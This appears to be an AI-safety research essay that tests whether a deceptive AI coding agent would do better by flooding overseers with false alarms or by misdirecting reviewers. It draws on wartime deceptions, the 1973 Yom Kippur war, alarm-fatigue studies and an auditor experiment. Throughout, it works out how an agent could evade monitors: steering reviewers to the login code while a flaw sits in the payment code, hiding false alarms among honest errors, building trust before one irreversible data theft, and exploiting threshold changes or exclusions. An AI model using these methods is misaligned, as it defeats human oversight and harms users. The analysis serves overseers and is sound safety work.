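The British bombing of Peenemünde, a German weapons research centre on the Baltic coast, shows how false alarms and misdirection can work together. In 1943 British intelligence had photographs of what seemed to be large rockets there. The evidence was real, but Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was at one time inclined to think the rockets were an elaborate hoax to hide a different weapon, according to *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of an official history of the Royal Air Force.

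The RAF sent 597 aircraft on the night of 17 August. The targets were small, so the crews had orders to bomb from 7,000 to 9,000 feet, about half their normal height, as Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid* explains. They would be in serious danger if German night fighters met them in force.

Eight Mosquitoes, which were fast, light bombers, therefore flew to Berlin to make the Germans think the city was the target. Similar flights had been going on for weeks. They set off sirens and sent tired workers to the shelters, though so few aircraft could do only a small part of the damage of a full attack. On the night of the raid, the Germans sent 203 fighters to Berlin, about 25 for every Mosquito.

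The earlier flights acted as repeated false alarms of a major attack. The Germans still took warnings about Berlin seriously, or the fighters would have stayed away. They seem to have learned from the flights to expect that aircraft approaching from that direction were heading for the city. The eight Mosquitoes then confirmed that expectation on the one night when it was badly wrong. The Germans also could not risk leaving Berlin undefended. An airman recalls on the history site Weapons and Warfare that they were very sensitive about the city, which made the trick believable.

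The deception worked for only part of the night. According to the official history, German fighters appeared over Peenemünde about ten minutes into the attack and soon became very active. Memorial Flight Club describes the diversion as successful for the first two waves of bombers but not for the last. The RAF lost 40 bombers, 29 of them from two groups that flew in the last wave and made up less than a third of the force. This contrast roughly indicates how much the misdirection protected the bombers while it worked, although some German fighters were also using new upward-firing guns that night, which accounted for several of the losses.

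The benefit to Britain is less certain. The official history cites Goebbels's diaries as evidence that the bombing delayed the German weapons by four to eight weeks. The officer who directed the bombing estimated six months, in an account held by The National Archives. Both estimates concern the damage from the bombs, not the effect of the diversion.

An AI agent could combine the strategies in a similar way. It might spend weeks recommending careful reviews of the login code, and reviewers would find the code sound and the advice reasonable. Once they were used to looking there first, the agent could put a flaw in the payment code. None of its earlier recommendations would need to be provably false.

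Such an agent might also have more time than the RAF did. A bombing raid reveals its target, and Daniel and colleagues observe that events eventually expose almost every military deception. A flaw may stay hidden for months after the reviewer approves the change.

### Choosing a deception to suit the target

Each type works better on some people than on others. The U.S. Army advises planners to use ambiguity-increasing deception against decision-makers who are indecisive or avoid risk, because they tend to delay when they face several possibilities. It recommends ambiguity-decreasing deception against strong-minded decision-makers who accept more risk, to make them "especially certain and very wrong."

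By this reasoning, a cautious reviewer who wants to settle every alarm would be more vulnerable to false alarms, while a confident one who trusts her own sense of where the risk lies would be more vulnerable to misdirection. The Army presents its advice as guidance for planners and cites no experiment that tested it. It would be even harder to say whether an AI monitor is cautious or confident, since its caution depends partly on the threshold its developers chose.

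The Army also warns that ambiguity-decreasing deception is harder to plan, because it requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy gathers and processes information. The deceiver has to fit a false lead to a particular person's beliefs, get it to her, and ensure that she interprets it as intended and that nothing else contradicts it. Daniel and colleagues describe several ways a planted signal can fail, from never arriving to arriving intact but being dismissed.

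A coding agent would escape some of these difficulties. Its summary goes directly to the reviewer in its own words, and it may be able to read the project's past reviews to learn what reviewers worry about. It often writes the code, the tests and the explanation, so it can make all three support the same story. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists the maxim that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. The agent's advantage shrinks if the reviewer's other information comes from tools the agent cannot influence.

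Recent fighting in Ukraine illustrates both approaches. Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine encouraged the belief that it could no longer attack on a large scale. Ryan and Singer see this as a use of Magruder's principle, and note that Ukraine tried to reinforce the belief among its own allies as well as the Russians. Russia sends dozens of decoy drones into Ukraine almost every night to overwhelm the air defences and hide which targets are real. Repetition may explain the difference. Ukraine needed its false story to hold only until one offensive had begun, but if Russia told a false story about its target every night, the story would soon stop working. An agent that wanted to get a single flaw past its reviewers would be in Ukraine's position, while one that misbehaved every day would be closer to Russia's.

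These cases show that misdirection can move large forces to the wrong place, but in each case the deceiver also used concealment, confusion or both. The preference for M-type deception therefore rests mainly on the reasoning about certainty and on planners' experience. The 1980 CIA paper shares that preference but acknowledges that its analysts knew of no data comparing the two types directly.

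## The case that drawing attention exposes the deceiver

False alarms and misdirection change what an overseer believes about an agent's work, but they can also change what she believes about the agent itself. If the agent in the online shop keeps triggering alarms over sound code, or keeps recommending files in which nobody finds a problem, she may start to wonder why. A capable AI might therefore do better to hide its wrongdoing and avoid drawing its overseers' attention at all.

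The argument is partly arithmetic and partly drawn from wartime deception. The Germans already knew that the Allies were their enemies, so an exposed trick could ruin an Allied plan, but the Allies had no reputation for honesty with them to lose. An AI agent has more to lose from exposure, because it depends on the trust of people who can shut it down.

### How suspicion builds up

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. It is simplest with odds, so that a 1% chance that an agent is deceptive becomes odds of 1 to 99:

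odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the agent is deceptive ÷ chance of the evidence if it is honest)

Suppose the overseer starts with a suspicion of 1%. An honest agent causes a certain kind of false alarm in 5% of weeks, while a deceptive one that wants to use up her checks does so in 50%. A week with such an alarm is ten times as likely to come from a deceptive agent, so it multiplies the odds by ten:

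| Weeks with a false alarm | Odds of deception | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

Quiet weeks count in the agent's favour. An honest agent has them 95% of the time and the deceptive one 50%, so each quiet week roughly halves the odds that the agent is deceptive. After two weeks with alarms, one quiet week would lower the overseer's suspicion from 50% to 35%. Counting both kinds of week, she would take six or seven weeks on average to reach even odds that this deceptive agent is deceptive. A more trusting overseer, who started at 1 in 10,000, would need only two more weeks with alarms to reach 91%, five instead of three.

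The calculation assumes that she can trace the alarms to this agent. It also assumes that the weeks are independent, so one false alarm from an honest agent does not make another more likely. False alarms are often not independent. At the company that sold drop tables, every sale set off the same alarm, so a hundred alarms were no more evidence of an attack than one. An analyst who multiplied the odds of an attack by ten for each alarm would soon have been wrongly certain that one was under way.

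The rates are harder to justify. Overseers could estimate the 5% from agents they trust, but nobody has a record of how often deceptive agents cause false alarms. The alarm must also be fairly rare. Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so an honest agent that took 1,000 actions a week would set off about four false alarms, and seeing at least one in a week would be almost no evidence of deception. Overseers would have to watch for unusual kinds or numbers of alarms.

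### What a single recommendation gives away

A recommendation to look closely at a piece of code is usually much weaker evidence of deception than a run of alarms, because honest agents also recommend checking code that turns out to be fine. Suppose this happens with 80% of an honest agent's recommendations and all of a deceptive agent's. One such recommendation would raise the probability that the agent is deceptive from 1% to about 1.25%. It would take 21 in a row to reach even odds, and a deceptive agent may need only one to misdirect its overseers.

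This depends on honest recommendations often failing to lead to a real problem. If nine in ten of an honest agent's recommendations did lead to one, a single failure would multiply the odds of deception by ten, as much as a week with a false alarm did above. Misdirection is therefore easiest to get away with where honest agents are poor judges of their own work.

The note becomes stronger evidence of deception if someone later finds the flaw in the payment code. Suppose honest agents have some sense of where they struggled, so half of the serious flaws they leave are in files they recommended for review, while a deceptive agent's flaws never are. Finding a serious flaw in a file the agent didn't recommend would then double the odds of deception. But a flaw that looked deliberate would probably be much stronger evidence than the note, and an agent that only hid the flaw, without trying to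 misdirect reviewers, would have left that evidence too.

The argument that drawing attention exposes a deceiver is stronger for floods of false alarms than for misdirection. An agent that sends reviewers to the wrong place once gives them little evidence of deception, unless they can show that it did not believe its own recommendation.

### Jones's argument about sources

Overseers can also compare an agent's story with information from other sources. The physicist R. V. Jones worked on scientific intelligence for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, he described a contest over channels of information such as spies, photographs and intercepted radio. One side opens as many channels as it can, while the other tries to block them or send false signals through them, preferably signals that agree with each other.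 Jones advised intelligence officers to add channels and to learn more from each one, so that a false signal would not be as sophisticated as a real one.

Suppose each channel has a 30% chance of exposing a false story, regardless of what the others show. The story survives one channel 70% of the time, three channels 34% of the time and five channels 17% of the time.

Learning more from a single channel can help as much as adding another. If the reviewer sees only the agent's note, she has to trust its claim that the login code was difficult. If she also has a full log of the session, she can check whether the agent struggled with it. She would have reason to doubt the note if the log showed that the agent wrote the code in one attempt, so the agent would have to fake the struggle as well to make the note convincing.

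The U.S. Army calls this argument "Jones' Dilemma" and, like Ryan and Singer, qualifies it because channels the deceiver controls help the deceiver. If the agent controls two of the five channels above, only the other three can expose it, and its chance of success goes back up to 34%. The two it controls may even supply false confirmation, as the agent's own tests and comments could.

The Allies had this kind of control over Germany's sources. Bacon (1998), in *Second World War Deception*, examined six large Allied deceptions and listed control of all the key channels of information among seven reasons for their success. The British had captured every known German agent in Britain and could use them to send false reports. They controlled all the spies whose reports seemed to Germany to confirm each other.

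Jones's argument less clearly favours concealment over misdirection. Extra channels make a hidden flaw easier to find whether or not the agent tries to draw attention elsewhere. Misdirection also requires the agent to keep its lead consistent, but this may be easy if little in the lead is false. For example, login code really is risky, so no scanner or second reviewer will contradict an agent that points this out. The Army similarly advises planners to use as little falsehood as they can, because each false element gives the target another chance to notice a contradiction.

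Overseers can also use good channels to clear an honest source. In December 1943, American commanders suspected that British evidence of a German flying bomb was a German trick to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They asked to send an expert to examine the work behind it. Jones resented the request but opened his files to the Princeton mathematician H. P. Robertson, who was convinced within an hour that the evidence was genuine. An overseer whose suspicion has reached 9% could likewise examine the agent's records before deciding whether to trust it. This would help distinguish honest agents from deceptive ones only if the records were complete and the agent could not edit them.

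### What deception costs the deceiver

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2012), a manual for the American armed forces, warns that a target that believes the story may still act unexpectedly. Even a successful deception can expose the methods behind it, or the channels through which the deceiver learns how the target is reacting. The manual therefore tells planners to decide in advance how to end each deception without leaving suspicious traces. A coding agent would find it difficult to avoid leaving such traces, because its notes and changes normally stay in the project's history.

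An overseer who recognises a deception can learn from it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, which replaced the 2012 manual, points out that an enemy's deception plan gives insight into the enemy's methods and aims. If the reviewer works out that the note about the login code was a decoy, she learns that the agent may be hiding something, probably outside the login code. She might then search the other files harder, as auditors have done after finding planted errors. An agent that had only concealed the flaw would not have given her this clue.

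Operation Barclay, the cover plan for the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, shows how much work a convincing false threat can take. History of War's *Operation Barclay* explains that Sicily was the obvious next target after Tunisia, because its air bases threatened shipping and Allied fighters could reach it from Malta. The Allies had to make other places look at least as likely. According to Bacon, they threatened southern France and the Balkans, including Greece and Crete, building on Hitler's existing fear of a Balkan invasion. They invented an army of 12 divisions in the eastern Mediterranean, sent false radio messages, set up dummy camps, recruited Greek interpreters and collected Greek maps and money. They also let a corpse carrying false plans wash up in Spain.

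The location of a false threat matters because the enemy may send troops there. The number of German divisions in the Balkans rose from eight to 18, far from Sicily. A sham threat to the toe of Italy might have been just as believable, but it could have drawn reinforcements to within a short crossing of the real landing. An agent that points a reviewer to the wrong file runs a similar risk. If she takes its warning about the login code seriously, she may delay the release or call in a security team that also reads the payment code.

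The Joint Chiefs' 2012 manual describes two unwanted reactions of this kind. An American unit of 1,100 people carried out 21 deceptions in Europe in 1944 and 1945. In one, it pretended that tanks were gathering near Brest, and the Germans apparently believed it. But nobody had coordinated the deception with a real American armoured unit, which then tried to attack there. In another, a German commander believed that American tanks were about to overrun him, so he attacked first.

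A deceiver needs feedback to notice such reactions in time. The Allies could read German radio messages, and learned from them that Hitler had believed the false plans found in Spain. A coding agent may see review comments and learn whether its change was approved. But it may not know what reviewers say to each other in private, and a suspicious reviewer can keep approving harmless changes while she investigates.

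Making a diversion credible also takes a lot of resources. In Operation Cockade, later in 1943, the Allies pretended they were about to invade at Boulogne, at Brest and in Norway, hoping to take pressure off other fronts and draw the German air force into a large battle. The planned landing at Brest was beyond the range of their tactical air support. Planners asked for 2,300 flights in two weeks from the American heavy bombers, which had flown only 5,356 in the previous eight months. The bomber force's commander objected, and the Royal Navy refused to risk two battleships as bait. Germany hardly reacted to the sham landing at Boulogne and moved ten divisions out of France.

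However, Cockade's failure does not seem to have made Germany harder to deceive. The operation left the Germans believing that the Allies had 51 divisions in the British Isles, when they had 17, and this helped the Normandy deceptions the following year. Perhaps the Germans dismissed the threats without realising that they were part of a plan. If overseers also ignore unconvincing leads instead of asking who produced them, a failed deception may do the agent little harm.

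Misdirection also takes much less effort for a coding agent than for an army. The Allies needed bombers and dummy camps, but an agent needs only a few sentences in a summary it has to write anyway. The main drawback for the agent is the risk of exposure, which depends on whether anyone keeps track of its false leads.

### When suspicion may come too late

An agent could escape suspicion if overseers cannot tell where its false alarms come from. In February 1942, German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while British radar was being jammed. According to the U.S. Army, the Germans had jammed the radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. The repetition did not make the operators suspicious because they thought it had a natural cause. Jones, who lived through the episode, instead attributed the failure to the tiredness that comes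 with a continuous watch.

If someone reads the logs, an alarm is usually easier to trace to the agent that set it off than jamming is to trace to its source. The exceptions are when many agents share an account or when the log records an alarm without the action that triggered it.

A deceptive agent can also hide its false alarms among honest mistakes, if those are common enough. If it caused false alarms in 10% of weeks, compared with 5% for an honest agent, overseers would need more than four years of records on average to reach even odds that it was deceptive. But it would add only one false alarm every 20 weeks, which would hardly use up the overseers' capacity for checks. Many copies of the same agent could do more while staying hidden, because each can add a little to a large total, unless overseers pool the records. With 100 copies that all behaved this way, and whose false alarms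 were independent, overseers could reach even odds from the combined records within a few weeks.

Honest mistakes help misdirection more, because it doesn't depend on volume. But it works only if honest agents recommend the wrong files fairly often and overseers don't notice when one agent's recommendations are consistently worse than the others'.

Finally, the agent may do its damage before suspicion has time to build. The Army advises planners to save their deceptions until the stakes are high, partly because a method may be worthless once they have used it. The British likewise held back their captured agents for the Normandy deception. An AI that needed to deceive its overseers only once could first build a record of honest recommendations, which would lower suspicion further.

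This works only if a single act achieves the agent's aim and the overseers cannot reverse it. Stealing customer records qualifies, because nobody can take them back, but a flaw in code the shop has not yet released does not. It also requires the overseers to wait for strong evidence before responding. At a suspicion of 9%, shutting the agent down might be excessive, but rereading its recent changes before the next release would be a small burden compared with a leak.

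## Whether repeated false alarms make people stop responding

While a false alarm lasts, it uses up checks. It does more lasting harm if it makes people respond less to later alarms. The view that false alarms are the greater danger depends heavily on this cry-wolf effect.

The CIA's 1980 paper on deception maxims looked for the effect in its historical database of military attacks:

| The defender's experience before the attack | Cases | Attacker achieved surprise |
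|---|---|---|
| Earlier false alerts | 26 | 24 (92%) |
| No earlier false alerts | 198 | 132 (67%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If false alerts made no difference and two thirds of all attacks achieved surprise, the probability of 24 or more surprises in 26 attacks would be about 1 in 400.

However, the 26 attacks may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to defenders losing faith in warnings. In a long crisis, one side may mass its troops and stand them down several times. This produces false alerts, but it also gives the attacker time to prepare and to pick a moment when the defender is off guard. Historians may also search harder for ignored warnings after a surprise than after an attack the defender saw coming. The database contains only attacks that took place, so it is missing some of the most useful alerts, which looked false because they persuaded an enemy to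 give up its plan.

Attackers also rarely needed the effect, since 132 of the 156 surprises came without any earlier false alert. According to the CIA paper, planners seldom caused false alerts on purpose. The British flights to Berlin before the raid on Peenemünde come close to an example, but the Germans responded too readily to the last alarm.

### Israel in 1973

The best-known example of the cry-wolf effect in war is Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973, which began a war that killed more than 2,600 Israelis. Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours' warning to call up the reservists it relied on. Military intelligence, under Eli Zeira, held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the conception".

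No attack had followed earlier warnings. Prime Minister Golda Meir called a consultation on 1 December 1972 after a series of intelligence reports, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought Egypt planned to renew the fighting at the beginning of 1973, probably with local shooting along the Suez Canal. In the spring, sources warned that Egypt and Syria might attack within weeks. Minutes described by The Jerusalem Post show that Zeira passed these warnings to ministers on 24 April but thought Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. In the usual account, the government mobilised some reservists anyway, at great expense, and no attack came.

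By the end of September, almost the whole Syrian army had moved into attack positions. Syria had about 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring. Egypt gathered its troops under cover of an annual exercise that it had announced far in advance. Units moved up to the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden there. Two days before the attack, Egypt announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers. Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, reminded Meir that his service had been right in May, and he again judged the risk of war to be low.

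Israel's leaders received definite warning at about 4:30 on the morning of the attack, nine and a half hours before it began, but the warning gave a start time four hours too late. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes a meeting just after eight at which the chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to call up reservists on a large scale and Dayan wanted a partial call-up. Meir sided with Elazar, but the war began while the reservists were still assembling.

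In *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*, the Israeli journalist Ron Ben-Yishai names the false alarm of May as one of three sources of the conception, along with contempt for Arab armies and the group dynamics of military intelligence. Zeira had doubted the warning, which came from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and events seemed to prove him right. Ben-Yishai argues that this led Meir, Dayan and Elazar to set aside their own worries in October, when Zeira was again unconcerned. On this account, the false alarm did harm mostly by raising Zeira's standing. A coding agent might gain credibility in the same way if it repeatedly insisted that its flagged code was harmless and turned out to be right.

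Historians disagree about whether there was a false alarm. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), an article based on the minutes of government and general staff meetings, argues that Israel's leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring. In its account, they called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and their other measures were for the longer term, including an instruction to the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer. If so, they cannot have learned from that spring that mobilising against a threat wasted money. But Shalev's reminder suggests that by October some officials remembered it as a false alarm.

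It is also unclear whether the warning was wrong. Ben-Yishai writes that Egypt and Syria did intend to attack in May but postponed because the Syrian president wanted more Soviet tanks. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a book chapter on Soviet and Egyptian preparations, mentions a costly Israeli alert in April but cites evidence that the two countries had already settled on October. Many Israelis believed that their own preparations had deterred the attack. If they were right, the alarm was correct and the response worked, and people drew the opposite of the right lesson.

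Israel's commanders also did not stop responding. Even (2019) points out in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front line. By noon the next day, 177 tanks were on the Golan Heights, facing Syria, and without the late reinforcements Israel would probably have lost the area. Ben-Yishai adds that the army stayed at increased readiness for months after the spring warning, training reservists and stocking ammunition, so reserve units reached the front within hours instead of days. The spring warning may have made Israel slower to believe the next one, but it may also have helped the army act faster once Israel believed it.

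The conception, Egypt's deception and trust in Zeira all made a response less likely, as any cry-wolf effect would have, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system can influence people even when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A reviewer complies when she opens a file because the monitor flagged it, and relies on the monitor when she skips a file because it wasn't flagged.

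Israel's leaders complied too little with the warnings they received, but they also relied on an alarm that was switched off. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Meir and Dayan were certain that secret listening devices would alert them to any Arab move, and did not know that the devices were off. Military intelligence had limited their use after one fell into Egyptian hands, and only Zeira could authorise turning them on.

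In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance (how seriously a reviewer takes alarms) but not reliance (how much the reviewer trusts silence). Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often silence is correct. In the earlier example of a monitor with about 100 alarms, about one in 99,000 unflagged actions was bad. Another 100 false alarms would halve the precision, but the rate of bad unflagged actions would barely change, to one in 98,000.

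Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while watching a simulated system for failures, with an automated aid to warn them. The aid was prone to false alarms for some students and to missing failures for others. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, as the theory predicts. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. The students apparently concluded from the false alarms that the aid was unreliable in general. The groups were small, so the experiment is better evidence that false alarms affect both responses than of how large each effect is.

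Other experiments also found that false alarms reduce compliance, but their results on reliance differ. In two experiments with simulated drones, false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. In another, where the aid was right between 55% and 100% of the time, both kinds of error reduced both responses, although false alarms reduced compliance more. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common but did better at their other task. A more sensitive alert misses fewer dangers, so the pilots may have felt able to look away while it was silent.

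The effect on reliance matters to a deceptive agent because a reviewer who stops trusting the monitor when it raises no alarm is more likely to read files it did not flag. If the monitor has missed the flaw in the online shop's payment code, she will find it only by reading those files. Flooding her with false alarms would weaken her response to alarms, but it might also prompt her to check unflagged files. If the agent has hidden the flaw well, it gains more from a monitor that she trusts. This drawback is smaller when she has time only for the alarms.

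### Tornado warnings and air traffic control

Students in a laboratory risk little by ignoring an alarm, so studies of people in real danger are a better test. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides some of the strongest evidence for the effect. The two economists compared casualties from American tornadoes from 1986 onwards with the share of earlier warnings in the area that had proved false, controlling for other influences on casualties. When that share was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period they used to calculate the share.

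Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms might also have weaker homes or storms that are harder to forecast, in ways their model did not fully capture. Still, the result held across several measures of the local false-alarm record, and the size of the effect is plausible. It suggests that false alarms lead some people to stop taking shelter, while most keep responding.

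Air traffic controllers, however, seem to keep responding to alerts even when many are false. Their computers raise a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 497 such alerts at five American control centres and found that 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, and no slower to respond to them. Aircraft at those centres also came too close together no more often than at the others.

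Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of this. They watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so they learn little from an alert and can dismiss a false one at a glance. A family in a house usually cannot see whether a tornado is coming. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), by the same team, notes that research in health care had found that false alarms cause a cry-wolf effect. Like the family, a nurse who hears an alarm from another room cannot see whether it is real, and she has to walk to the patient to find out.

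The controllers' alerts were also unusually reliable. More than half were correct, compared with under 1% of the alarms in the earlier example of an AI monitor, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if almost every alert had been false. It also covered only five centres and could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some controllers work with far worse alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged to be false. Such a system would be a much harsher test of the cry-wolf effect, but two true alerts are too few to measure much about how controllers respond to real conflicts. AI monitors will probably have the same problem, because overseers who get the most false alarms will have the fewest true ones with which to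 check whether their response has weakened.

False alarm rates can be overstated when they are inferred from how people respond. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American en-route centres were nuisances, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded. If controllers had learned to ignore some true alerts, this method could have counted those as nuisances too, making the alarms look less reliable than they were. A company that counts every dismissed alarm from its AI monitor as false would make the same mistake.

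### When ignoring alarms is reasonable

Part of what people call the cry-wolf effect is sensible. If a check always finds the problem and prevents the harm, it is worth making when:

precision × harm prevented > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $20, about the price of one of Anthropic's automated code reviews. If 1% of alarms are correct, a check is worthwhile when missing a real problem would cost more than $2,000. If extra false alarms lower that share to 0.5%, the threshold rises to $4,000. A reviewer who then stops checking alarms about $3,000 problems has made a reasonable decision, but an agent that caused those false alarms would still benefit.

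An overseer who ignores alarms because most have been false makes a mistake if she also stops checking alarms about customers' payment details, where the harm could be enormous. It is also a mistake to keep ignoring alarms after their precision has recovered, or to distrust one monitor because another was unreliable. The tornado study cannot distinguish these mistakes from a reasonable response to the odds. A family that shelters less often after many false warnings may have judged its risk correctly, even if a tornado later kills them.

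The formula also helps to explain why Israel's leaders were slow to mobilise. Calling up reservists was expensive, so they needed more confidence in a warning than someone who only has to go down to a cellar. But they also stood to lose much more if the warning was true, and the evidence was stronger in October than in May. One earlier false alarm was a reason to trust the next warning somewhat less, but it should not have outweighed the stronger evidence.

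The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real but moderate in most settings where researchers have measured it. It is likely to be strongest when almost all alarms are false, checking takes a lot of effort, and the person has no other way to judge whether an alarm is real. People's experience with a particular kind of alarm may also matter, since they can learn to dismiss one kind while taking others seriously.

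Like the controller, a code reviewer can look at the evidence behind an alarm. But if the code is long or complicated, looking takes a full check, and she can make only a few of those, which puts her closer to the family in the house. Better explanations of each alarm would let her dismiss many false alarms in seconds, as the controller can. They would help only if they came from a source the agent could not influence.

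### What carries over to automated monitors

An AI monitor does not get tired. If it scores each action separately, it will score the same action about the same whether it is the first alarm of the day or the thousandth. But a monitor might learn to discount alarms that resemble earlier ones if it can see those alarms and the reviewers' decisions about them, or if developers retrain it on those decisions. Reviewers who had dismissed true alarms too quickly would then pass their mistakes on to the monitor.

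False alarms can lead to misses more directly when they prompt people to raise the threshold, the score at which the monitor sounds an alarm. Designers of safety-critical alarms tend to set it low because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, but the people who answer the alarms may later want it higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters adopted "a higher threshold for warning" without getting better at predicting tornadoes, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more storms. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms because his research had linked them to deaths.

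Whether a higher threshold helps a deceptive agent depends on how many checks the overseer can make. Suppose the developers of the monitor in the earlier example respond to complaints by raising the threshold, so that it catches 60% of bad actions instead of 90% but wrongly flags 0.2% of good ones instead of 1%. For 10,000 actions, one of them bad, the overseer's chance of checking the bad action changes as follows:

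| | Alarms if the bad action is flagged | Chance with 20 random checks of alarms | Chance if every alarm gets a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | about 101 | 18% | 90% |
| Higher threshold | about 21 | 57% | 60% |

With a higher threshold, an overseer who could check everything is a third less likely to catch the bad action, but one with 20 checks is three times as likely to catch it, because she no longer spends most of them on weak alarms. An agent that provoked false alarms to get the threshold raised might make a busy overseer more effective. The 60% and 0.2% are invented, and the result would be worse if the monitor lost more of its ability to catch bad actions. An overseer who already opened the highest-scoring alarms first would gain much less, because she was already ignoring the weak ones.

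Raising the threshold is more clearly harmful when the monitor acts without waiting for a person. Claude Code's monitor works this way, so it has no queue of alarms that a higher threshold could shorten. A higher threshold would save users some interruptions but let more bad actions through. Developers may still be tempted to raise it, because wrong blocks annoy users, who can complain, while nobody may notice a bad action that the monitor allowed.

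A higher threshold also applies to everything the agent does, and the agent may not know exactly what the threshold is. To benefit, the agent would have to keep its bad action's score between the old threshold and the new one. The kind of exclusion that security teams write is easier to exploit because it covers a particular folder or type of action, and the agent may be able to find out which one by seeing what is no longer blocked.

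## Whether searching the wrong place reassures the searcher

An overseer who follows a false lead, like one who answers a false alarm, checks something and finds nothing wrong. Repeated false alarms can teach her to take alarms less seriously. A single believable lead may affect her differently, because she expected to find a problem there. She may conclude that the rest of the work is probably sound too, or she may wonder where the problem really is. The argument that misdirection is the greater danger depends on her being reassured.

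Auditing offers the most direct test of that assumption, and research on how people search images adds related evidence. None of it involved AI.

### An experiment on auditors

Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, asked whether a company's managers can protect a false figure by steering auditors away from it. He had reason to think managers try this. A former manager at a technology company had told him that when auditors found corrections that would lower profits, the manager pointed them to others that would raise profits.

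Luippold gave 76 auditors the accounts of an invented packaging manufacturer. The auditors had four years' experience on average, and about two thirds worked for the four largest accounting firms. They were asked to do an analytical review, which means comparing this year's figures with earlier ones and looking for unexplained changes. Audit teams use the results to decide what to test in detail. They often do no other check on the pay a company owes its staff, so they may never find an error there that looks normal at this stage.

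The company had understated staff pay by about $450,000, which let it beat analysts' profit forecast. If the auditors corrected the error, the company would miss the forecast. Luippold split the amount between several accounts to make it harder to find, but each part was still more than twice the $100,000 he had told the auditors to treat as significant.

He then varied two things. Half of the auditors read a warning from management that the person in charge of long-term assets, such as equipment, had left, and that her replacement came from the factory floor with little accounting experience. For about half of the auditors, those same assets contained two easy errors of about $450,000 each. The errors cancelled out, so they had no effect on profit. This made four groups:

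| Warning about long-term assets | Easy errors in those assets | Found the hidden error | Found it, leaving out long lists | Mean effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 5 of 17 (29.4%) | 0.19 |
| No | Yes | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 5 of 17 (29.4%) | 0.17 |
| Yes | No | 5 of 21 (23.8%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0.04 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 of 17 (47.1%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | 0.27 |

The auditors could list as many suspected errors as they liked, so someone who named every account would be certain to include the right one. Luippold's main measure therefore penalised wrong guesses:

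effectiveness = (1 if the auditor found the hidden error, otherwise 0) ÷ (1 + number of sound areas listed)

An auditor who named staff pay and no sound areas scored 1. Listing three sound areas as well reduced the score to 0.25, and anyone who missed the hidden error scored 0. To account for guesswork in another way, he also compared detection rates without the auditors who had listed five or more sound areas.

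The warning seems to have hurt auditors when the area was clean and helped them when it contained errors. Warned auditors scored 0.04 on average when the area was clean and 0.27 when it contained the easy errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). It is less certain that the warning's effect depended on what the area contained. If it did not, a pattern at least this strong would still appear about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% limit.

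### How strong the result is

There is weaker evidence that a manager can hide an error better by pointing auditors to a clean area than by saying nothing. The mean score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, but a difference that large could easily be chance in groups of about 20 (p = 0.12). The raw detection rates hardly differed, at 6 of 19 and 5 of 21.

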